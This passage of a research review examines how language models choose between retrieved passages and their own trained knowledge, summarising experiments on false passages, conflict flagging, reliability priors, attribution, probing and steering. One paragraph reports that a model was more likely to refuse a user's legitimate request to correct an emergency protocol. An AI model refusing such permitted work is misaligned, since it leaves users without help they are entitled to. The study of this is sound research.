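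This suggests that giving the passage priority causes the harm and that checking undoes part of it. The evidence is incomplete because the researchers did not run Passage-first on the earlier events, where Verify did the most harm, and the prompts also differ in other wording. Two more checking prompts tell the model to use the passage if it seems reliable and otherwise allow it to answer from its own knowledge. Both also raised o4-mini's rate above Baseline, to 89.5% and 93.0%. Asking this model to judge a passage may make it rely on the passage more, even without an unconditional priority rule.

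The most successful remedy was a prompt called *Adversarial-Aware*, which warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading and gives priority to the model's own knowledge. On the earlier events, it lowered the rate of false answers on known items from 33.1% under Baseline to 12.9% for GPT-5.1, and from 63.2% to 29.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point in every model. The prompt also restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had replaced with false ones under Verify, and 611 of o4-mini's 707.

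A true passage about an earlier event usually agrees with what the model learned in training, so telling the model to prefer its memory does little harm on these questions. It should do more harm when a fact has changed since training, because the prompt describes a passage that contradicts the model's knowledge as likely wrong. If a model learned that Argentina are football's world champions and is then given a correct report of Spain's victory, this instruction favours "Argentina". On the 902 later questions, the researchers tried the prompt only with o4-mini. The rate of false answers fell from 82.3% to 75.2%, and accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points.

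### The same passage in different tasks

FutureBench varies the instructions for one task, question answering. Sun and colleagues instead varied the task and kept the underlying knowledge the same. They started with questions that had two conflicting answers in published datasets. They asked each model, in several wordings, whether each answer was correct, and used a question for that model only if it consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other.

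One question asks for the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. Suppose a model believes that the answer is fishing, and the passage states that many residents work in fields such as IT, medicine, engineering and trading. The right response depends on the task:

- If the task is to copy the sentence that answers the question, the model should copy the one about IT and the other fields.
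- If it is to answer only from the passage, the model should choose "IT, medicine, engineering, trading".
- If it is to ignore the passage, the model should choose "fishing".
- If it is to combine the passage with its own knowledge, the model should give both answers.

A fifth task supplies a passage for each answer and also expects both. The researchers used passages that agreed with the model's belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. An implausible one states that the US Navy began using the Whitehead torpedo, which it adopted in the 1890s, in 1752. They also added explanations to some of the plausible contradictions. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights scored as follows on three of the tasks:

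| Task | Agrees | Plausible contradiction | Plausible, with explanation | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a sentence | 78.4 | 79.5 | 82.8 | 81.2 |
| Answer only from the passage | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 | 41.6 |
| Answer only from memory | 76.7 | 25.7 | 4.1 | 48.4 |

The first row gives word overlap (F1), and the others give the percentage of correct choices. Contradiction did not hurt copying, which needs almost no knowledge of the subject. When the model had to answer from the passage, an implausible claim did the most harm, because the model tended to reject it. When the model had to answer from memory, a plausible claim did more harm than an implausible one. Adding an explanation raised the score by 15 points in the passage task and lowered it by 22 in the memory task, so whether a more persuasive passage helps depends on which source the user wants the model to answer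 from.

GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern in the memory task, even though the prompt told it to ignore everything supplied and answer from its own belief. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its belief, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly. Stronger wording did not solve the problem in a smaller model, Mistral 7B. With plausible contradictions, it scored 18.5% in the memory task when told to "try" to use its own knowledge and 23.1% when given a firmer instruction to do so.

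These results show that conflict affects some tasks much more than others, but they don't establish that the amount of knowledge involved is the reason. The sentence-copying task also differed in format, since the others were multiple-choice. If the models' beliefs were as firm as the selection was meant to ensure, the models should have scored close to 100% when answering from memory with an agreeing passage. Qwen2.5 scored only 76.7%, so some of its errors under conflict probably reflect unstable beliefs.

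### Wording that says nothing about sources

Parts of a prompt that give no instruction about sources can affect the answer as much as those that do. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models by stating a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asking for the capital. Qwen3 with 14 billion weights never gave the true capital in a question-and-answer format, but gave it 95.0% of the time when they replaced the question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of".

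"Of course" may suggest that a well-known fact will follow, and so hint that the model should use its memory. Someone who tried only the first wording would have concluded that this model always follows the passage.

Irrelevant text between the false statement and the question also had large effects, in opposite directions for different models. With about 128 tokens on plant cells inserted, Pythia 2.8B gave the false capital 93% of the time, up from 29%. The same text lowered the rate by 38.8 percentage points in the 3-billion-weight base version of Ministral-3. Adding a second copy of the false statement had a more consistent effect in the Pythia family, where every model then gave the false capital between 85% and 97% of the time.

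Some properties of the model and the subject matter too:

- Larger models tended to favour memory. The rank correlation between size and the rate of remembered answers was 0.53 over all six kinds of fact the researchers tested.
- In 17 of the 31 models, memory won clearly more often for countries whose names are common in text. The effect was absent in the largest model, Qwen3 with 32 billion weights.
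- Further training after the initial phase had no consistent effect. It raised the rate of remembered answers by 20.9 points in Ministral-3's Instruct models and lowered it by 12.7 points in Qwen3.

All the models received plain text to continue, without chat formatting, and the main test allowed at most ten tokens. This treats the models alike, but people don't normally use models trained for conversation or long reasoning this way. The exact rates may not carry over to a chatbot, and an experimenter would have to try several wordings there too.

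### Answers that report the conflict

A model can tell the user that the sources disagree instead of choosing between them. Luo and colleagues measured how often five recent models do this. They gave each model a document that supported a wrong option and asked it to reply with the letter of an option and a justification of two to four sentences. Only about a third of the responses pointed out the conflict, although the models had reliably answered the same questions correctly without the document.

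The researchers distinguish *silent adoption*, where the model gives the document's false answer without comment, from *flagged adoption*, where it points out the conflict but gives that answer anyway. Silent adoption was more common. Models that flagged a conflict were much more likely to keep their own answer, but this does not establish that flagging helps, because an obvious error in the document could lead a model both to flag the conflict and to keep its answer.

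Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning, which many chat services hide, than in the justifications they gave the user. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged it more often in its justifications.

Asking for an explanation doesn't reliably get a model to report the conflict either. Lai and Huang took 31 questions on which o4-mini had abandoned a correct answer under Verify. They asked the model to state what it knew, compare that with the passage and then answer. It gave the false answer on 27 of them, and its responses never mentioned its original answer or a conflict.

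Luo and colleagues also embedded the false documents in realistic requests. In one, a user asks for help updating an emergency department's protocol for stab wounds to the chest. The attached document recommends draining the space around the lungs, but the patient in the original question needs fluid removed from around the heart. GPT-5.4 was more likely than the other models to do what the user asked and correct the error. Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse. Only these two models complied less often with requests for official documents than with requests for things like personal notes.

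The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. This is worrying because people are also less likely to notice a plausible error. However, the same five models had rated the documents' plausibility, and the top rating meant the content agreed with established knowledge. A model that misses an error will both rate the document highly and fail to flag it, so the ratings partly measure the same failure as the flags.

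Reporting conflicts also produces false alarms. Pham and Tran built a system that states what the supplied facts imply separately from the model's own knowledge. When the facts were wrong, the version built on Qwen3.5 with 35 billion weights flagged a conflict 76.9% of the time. It gave a wrong answer without a warning 11.1% of the time, compared with 69.2% for an ordinary prompt that returned only a short answer, which left no room for a warning. When the facts were right, the same version still flagged a conflict in 12.7% of cases. Pham and Tran did not test whether people read such warnings or act on them.

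### How often the passages are wrong

Many applications need a single answer, so someone still has to decide when the passage should override what the model learned in training. Pham and Tran argue that no rule fixed in advance can be best in every case, because the right choice depends on how often the passages are wrong.

A correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. An answer with probability *q* of being correct therefore scores *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 points on average. The system should answer if its best candidate has a probability above one half of being correct, and otherwise abstain.

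Let π be the share of passages that are right, among those that give an answer. For a rule that takes no account of π, the expected score is

*S*(π) = π · *S*(1) + (1 − π) · *S*(0),

where *S*(1) is its average score when the passages are right and *S*(0) its average when they are wrong. Plotted against π, this is a straight line. The best achievable score at each π is the highest point on any of the possible lines, which together form a curve that bends upwards. A fixed rule can match this curve where it happens to be the best rule, but falls below it everywhere else. The argument assumes that only the share of right passages changes between settings, and that right and wrong passages each look the same everywhere.

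For a single conflict, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the passage is right and memory wrong:

*P*(passage right | *E*) / *P*(memory right | *E*) = (ρ₁ / ρ₂) · *P*(*E* | passage right) / *P*(*E* | memory right).

Here *E* is the evidence in this case, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the shares of conflicts in which the passage and memory are right. The ratio ρ₁ / ρ₂ gives the prior odds for the passage. Suppose the evidence favours memory by three to one. If passages are right nine times as often as memory in conflicts, the odds are still three to one for the passage, so the model should follow it. If the two are right equally often, the odds are three to one for memory, and the model should follow memory instead.

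The size of the disagreement can't replace the prior, because it doesn't show which source is wrong. AdaCAD, a version of context-aware decoding, favours the passage more strongly the more the passage changes the model's predictions. Pham and Tran found that, when the supplied facts were wrong, the average strength AdaCAD set for Llama 3.1 did not differ clearly between cases where the model's memory was right (0.375) and cases where it was wrong (0.367). On 267 questions that the model could answer without the passage, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the supplied facts were wrong, compared with 19.9% for an ordinary prompt.

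They tested the main argument on GRACE, a set of questions that come with facts from Wikidata, either intact or altered to support a wrong answer. The scores below are the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, for Qwen3.5:

| Method | Right facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 70.5 | −63.9 |
| Astute RAG, which starts from the model's memory | 40.1 | −8.4 |
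| Pham and Tran's system, with π set to 0.25 | 64.3 | 17.9 |

The first two methods behave as the argument predicts. The ordinary prompt is better if more than about 65% of the facts are right, and Astute RAG is better otherwise. But the third row suggests that the prior matters less than the paper's title implies. If π stays at 0.25 whatever the true share, the system's score is also a straight line, and it is higher than that of every other method the researchers tested on Qwen3.5 until about 91% of the facts are right. Much of the system's advantage comes from better evidence. Before answering, the model writes down what it knows, and a small additional network estimates how reliable each statement is. Removing these notes lowered the overall score by 21.7 points.

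A correct prior also can't make up for poor estimates of the evidence. On *ClashEval*, where 89% of the documents contained an altered answer, the Llama 3.1 version of the system gave its answers an average probability of 49%, but only 18% were right. It scored −29.1, while a method that ignored the documents and often abstained scored −9.5.

FutureBench provides another test because its two prompts, Baseline and Verify, are also fixed rules. On the later events, Verify mostly replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers with abstentions. Per 100 questions, this gained about 10.7 points with false passages and lost about 15.6 with true ones. Verify is worth using for this model only if more than about 59% of the passages are false. The threshold is about 62% for Llama 4 Maverick and 81% for DeepSeek-V3. For o4-mini, Verify did worse with both kinds of passage, so no share of false passages would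 justify using it.

Few developers know what share of their passages is wrong. They can estimate it by having people check a sample, but the share may differ between subjects, and an attacker can change it. Unlike FutureBench's passages, real documents also have publishers and dates, which offer evidence about whether an individual document is right.

The choice also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and abstaining scores zero, the system should answer only when the probability of being correct exceeds *c* / (1 + *c*). With *c* = 9, the threshold is 90%. A medical advice system with that penalty should abstain in many conflicts where a trivia game could pick the likelier answer.

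## Whether reliance seen under conflict holds when passage and memory agree

Experimenters use conflicting passages because a substitute answer reveals its source. In ordinary use, most passages are right and the model often knows the answer already. Anyone who applies a follow rate to that situation is making an inference:

1. Given a passage in which the United States declares war on Taiwan, the model answers "Taiwan", so it took the answer from the passage.
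2. The matched passage is the same except that it names Germany.
3. So when the model answers "Germany" with the matched passage, it took that answer from the passage too.

A model that relies on the passage when it conflicts with memory may also do so when the two agree, but the first doesn't establish the second. Only the passage could have supplied "Taiwan", whereas either the passage or memory could have supplied "Germany". The false name "Taiwan" may also change how the model processes the rest of the passage.

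A hypothetical model, the *doubter*, recalls an answer first and gives it unless something in the prompt casts doubt on it. If something does, such as an unexpected name, the doubter takes its answer from the passage instead. Its follow rate is 100%, yet it answers every known item from memory when the passage is matched. Another hypothetical model, the *reader*, takes its answer from any passage that contains one. On known items, both models answer "Taiwan" with the conflicting passage and "Germany" in the other three runs, so we can't tell them apart by their final answers.

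The doubter arguably uses the matched passage too, since it has to process the text to find nothing wrong, but confirming an answer is different from supplying it. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants a model to adopt updated facts, because both models do. It matters for citations, which are faithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense only if the document helped to produce the statement.

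A low follow rate on conflicting passages can also understate how much a model uses passages that agree with its memory. This would be the case for a model like the Qwen2.5 model that dismissed most of Hagström and colleagues' conflicting passages as irrelevant.

Scores based on probabilities can detect when a matched passage makes a remembered answer more likely, but not if the model was already certain of it. In tests with invented facts, the model has no memory of the answer, so these tests can't show what happens when passage and memory agree.

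### Removing the passage

Another approach, used by several *context attribution* methods, is to remove part of the text and measure how much less likely the model's response becomes. These methods have trouble with facts the model already knows. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a document that correctly states that a command works in version 1 of pandas, a data-analysis library. If the model already knows this, removing the sentence changes little, so the sentence gets a low score, as an irrelevant one would, even though it supports the answer.

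The researchers tested four methods of scoring text segments on three open models. To control what the models knew, they trained each one further on a collection of cybersecurity texts and compared it with the original. Each question came with three segments from those texts and three from texts outside the training. If the scores depended only on how well a segment supported the answer, its rank should have stayed the same after training. The overlap between the rankings before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings.

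Trinh and colleagues also used the scores to guess whether each segment's content was already in the weights. Even the best method was only 52% accurate, about the same as chance. The guesses were checked against labels that record which texts the model had trained on, not which source it used for a particular answer. The result therefore doesn't show how often models use matched passages, but it shows that a low removal score is poor evidence that a model didn't use the passage.

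### Measurements inside the network

Researchers with access to a model's internal states can look for traces of copying. An early example is Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*. They studied ATLAS, a system whose language model trained together with its retriever. They kept only questions that it answered correctly both with and without a passage, replaced the answer in the passage, and measured

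*Y* = log [*P*(substitute answer | passage) / *P*(true answer | passage)].

*Y* is positive when the substitute is more likely than the original answer. The increase in *Y* after the replacement shows how strongly the model copies. To find where the copying happens, the researchers saved an internal state from the run with the altered passage and inserted it into a run with the original one. If *Y* rose, that state carried some of the effect. The states at the answer's name had the largest effect.

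In a second experiment, the researchers added noise to the words for the subject and the relation, such as "Sweden" and "capital". The results suggest that early layers determine whether the passage is relevant and later layers extract the answer. The relevance check can be crude. Asked for the capital of Sweden and given a passage stating only that Milan became well known in Sweden, ATLAS answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.98. When the passage instead stated that Milan was the capital of Italy, ATLAS answered "Stockholm".

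This is some evidence that reliance seen under conflict also holds under agreement. Matched and swapped passages contain the same subject and relation, so a relevance check based on those words should treat them alike. But *Y* can't confirm that it does, because both sources give "Stockholm" when the passage is matched, and the answer's probability doesn't show which one supplied it. ATLAS was also trained to use retrieved text, so Farahani and Johansson caution that ordinary language models may behave differently.

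Two related studies tested passages that contained the right answer. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) reports tests of Llama 2 and Phi-2 on more than 1,200 prompts about known facts. The models' recall without a passage depended heavily on the internal state at the last word of the subject's name. That state mattered less when a passage was supplied, and information flowed directly from the answer in the passage to the position where the model produces its own. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) describes the same pattern. These results show that models copy answers they could have recalled more directly than any follow rate does. However, the passages were short and synthetic, and memory may still have played some part.

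Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, argue that experiments based on conflict mix up where an answer comes from with how the model resolves a disagreement. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, on examples without conflicts. If the model could recall a name, they removed it from the passage so that the answer had to come from memory. They left in the names it could not recall, so those answers had to come from the passage.

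On questions the model could answer from either the passage or memory, the probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the passage. On known facts paired with irrelevant passages, it attributed 92% to memory, so it was not simply detecting that a passage was present. It also worked reasonably well on conflicts it had not been trained on, scoring 0.77 to 0.81 out of 1 on three models of 7 to 8 billion weights.

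The 87.1% comes closest to directly answering whether reliance holds when passage and memory agree, but nobody can check it because these answers have no known source. The probe's training also included no cases where both sources were available. When Brink and colleagues used unrelated passages that happened to contain the right name, the probe's score fell to 0.72. Every matched passage contains the right name, so some of the 87.1% may reflect the name being present, not the model using it.

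A newer measure needs no trained probe. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, looked at the part of a model's internal state that has almost no direct effect on which word comes next. They call this part the dark space. If *h* is the internal state, a list of numbers, and *h*_d is its component in the dark space, the *Dark Matter Ratio* is

DMR = ‖*h*_d‖ / ‖*h*‖,

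where ‖·‖ is the length of a list treated as an arrow. They propose that a higher ratio means more reliance on the passage.

To test whether the dark space matters for reading, they shuffled its component among the words of a prompt in four middle layers. With conflicting passages made from Natural Questions, the share of items on which Qwen3-8B preferred the passage's answer fell from 88% to 22%. Shuffling a different component, chosen to do similar damage to the model's general performance, lowered that share only to 81%. On yes-or-no questions about cities, asked without a passage, the dark shuffle lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99%. In Llama 3.1, it reduced the preference for the passage's answer much less, from 83% to 65%.

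Unlike the follow rate, the ratio can be computed for a matched passage. But Kuleshova and colleagues ran these causal tests only with conflicting passages and with no passage. Using the ratio to measure reliance when passage and memory agree therefore assumes that the dark space plays the same role as under conflict, which is the inference in question. Kuleshova and colleagues also used the ratio, usually with a measure of memory use, to detect unsupported statements in answers and summaries. Depending on the model and task, the combined detector ranked an unsupported response above a supported one 58% to 77% of the time, where chance is 50%.

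### Steering with matched and irrelevant passages

Some researchers change internal states to control which source a model follows. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, ran questions with and without a conflicting passage and averaged the internal states at the end of each kind of prompt. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, *v*. They then added a multiple of it to the state *h* in a new run:

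*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

A positive α pushes the model towards its memory and a negative α towards the passage. As a control, they computed *v* again using matched passages and irrelevant ones. These are the percentages of answers from memory when they pushed models towards memory on four sets of conflicts:

| Question set | No steering | Direction from conflicting passages | From matched passages | From irrelevant passages |
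|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.9 | 86.5 | 72.6 | 74.0 |
| CounterFact | 36.0 | 54.4 | 46.1 | 49.1 |
| MemoTrap | 67.1 | 84.1 | 71.7 | 75.3 |
| MacNoise | 46.2 | 73.5 | 67.1 | 62.1 |

Lou and colleagues stress that the direction from conflicting passages worked best on every set, and conclude that it captures more than sensitivity to added text. That seems right, but the other two directions produced about 80% as much gain on ParaConflict. The directions were also similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.875 to 0.899, where 1 means identical.

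Irrelevant passages also gave a similar direction, even though they contain no answer to use. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from simply having extra text in the prompt, and the similarity doesn't show that models process matched and conflicting passages in the same way. Jeripity Venkata cites an earlier finding that is consistent with this. When six models received a passage with questions they could answer without it, they disregarded their trained answer in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant.

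Conflict made more of a difference when the researchers pushed the model toward the passage. On ParaConflict, the direction from conflicting passages raised the share of answers from the passage by 14.8 points, compared with 2.7 for matched passages and 1.5 for irrelevant ones. On CounterFact, it raised the share by 3.3 points, while the other two directions lowered it. On MemoTrap, however, all three produced large gains. Overall, a model's response to conflict seems to include something that is absent or weaker when the passage and memory agree.

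The method is also less precise than a switch between two sources. On MacNoise prompts without a conflicting passage, pushing the model towards memory lowered its accuracy from 100% to 80.8%, although memory was right. Even a precise method would show only that changing a state can change the answer. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) notes that such results leave open whether an unedited model uses the same states to choose. The study estimates directions from prompts where passage and memory agree. It then swaps the naturally occurring values along those directions between conflict prompts with high-authority sources and conflict prompts with low-authority sources.

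### Asking the model

Asking the model where its answer came from would be simpler. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, did this with four open models and simple facts such as the capital of France. The models output "context" after a document that stated the answer, true or false, and "knowledge" after an irrelevant one. The researchers kept only the runs that fitted this pattern, at least 92% in nearly every condition.

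They then investigated what these reports depend on. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each word in a cache and draws on them later. The researchers let the model answer, edited the cache, and only then asked about the source. The table gives the percentage of reports that changed:

| What they replaced in the cache | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
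| The document | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The question, after a false document, with one from a run with an irrelevant document | 97.9 | 100 | 100 | 14.2 |
| The question, after an irrelevant document, with one from a run with a false document | 86.6 | 90.6 | 6.7 | 100 |
| The question and the answer, from a run with the same answer but a different source report | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The models could quote the replacement document, but they didn't use it to work out where their answer had come from. What they reported depended on what they had stored while reading the question and answering. Swapping only the question gave uneven results, especially in the two larger models, which suggests that some of the relevant information is stored with the answer.

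The last row concerns agreement directly. The model answered "Paris" in both runs, once after reading that Paris is the capital of France and once after an irrelevant or neutral sentence. The question and answer were worded identically, so comparing final answers would not have distinguished the runs, but the stored results differed enough to reverse the report.

The meaning of the stored difference is less clear. Afendulev and colleagues point out that it could reflect which evidence was available, which the model used, or both. The doubter could recall "Paris", register that the document agrees, and later report "context". To connect the stored results with actual choices, they also steered the models during answering. With false documents, steering switched 71% of OLMo-3-7B's answers and 51% of Qwen3-8B's from the document to memory, although the models had been prompted to use the document.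 That is good evidence of a connection, but a switch is visible only when the two sources give different answers.

### Training a model to give both answers

A model could also learn to report the answer from each source separately. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2023) trained T5 with 11 billion weights on matched, conflicting, random and empty passages to give two answers to every question, one from the passage and one from memory. The target for the memory answer was always the original reference answer, while the target for the passage answer depended on the passage and was "unanswerable" when the passage was random or empty.

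When the passage conflicted with memory, the model separated its passage answer from its memory answer fairly well. The two were identical only 18.5% of the time, and the passage answer was right 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.8% for a model with ordinary training. For example, given a passage saying that John Locke sculpted the Pietà, the model gave "John Locke" as the passage answer and "Michelangelo" as the memory answer.

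If the memory answer really came from memory, its accuracy should not depend on the passage. The researchers found that it did:

| Passage | Memory answer correct |
|---|---|
| Matched | 74.9% |
| Conflicting | 44.7% |
| Empty | 31.1% |
| Random | 30.2% |

With a matched passage, the model appeared to remember more than twice as many answers as it could give without one. Much of this difference comes from how the model was trained. When the passage was matched, the target answers for the passage and for memory were the same, so the model could succeed by writing the passage's answer twice. Its two answers agreed 93.6% of the time with matched passages.

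The conflicting passages also helped, although they no longer contained the right name. Neeman and colleagues suggest that the model picked up hints from the rest of the text. Adding a "memory" answer makes conflicts easier to see, but that answer may still draw on the passage. The no-passage run is therefore still the better test of what a model remembers.

### Longer answers

Most of these experiments concern answers of a few words, but a longer answer may mix statements from the passage with statements from memory. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, built a framework called CoPE to measure this mix. They gave models up to 50 sentences from a Wikipedia article and asked them to use the sentences to write about the topic. Software split each response into single facts, and an entailment model checked whether the passage supported each one. The *contextual knowledge*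 score is the percentage of facts judged to be supported.

In a later version of the paper, Tao and colleagues report that only about 50% to 76% of the output was grounded in the passage, even when passage and memory agreed. They also tested 20 topics with true sentences and with versions in which they had swapped names to make every sentence false:

| Model | Supported by true passage | Supported by false passage |
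|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.1% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.1% | 68.3% |
| o3 | 49.6% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 55.3% | 52.9% |

A true statement that the passage supports may come from memory, so the scores in the middle column could overstate use of the passage. Statements that the passage doesn't support may be remembered facts, new inferences or inventions. The basic prompt didn't forbid outside information, so a score below 100% is not necessarily a failure.

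The false passages are more informative because a model is unlikely to have the same false statements in memory. GPT-4o must therefore have taken most of its 69.4% on these passages from the text. If it treated true passages the same way, nearly all of its 72.1% on those would come from the text too. The small difference between the two figures makes this plausible, but GPT-4o could still be recalling familiar facts from memory until it meets something unexpected.

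Tao and colleagues also found evidence that models use a passage when it agrees with their memory. Models included more facts from the beginning of a passage than from the end. They might have remembered the opening of each Wikipedia article better, so the researchers shuffled the sentences for 450 questions. The pattern changed by only about 5%. Memory alone would not make a model favour the facts that come first in a shuffled passage, so the passage must influence which facts the model mentions. The model could still have recalled the details of each fact from its weights.
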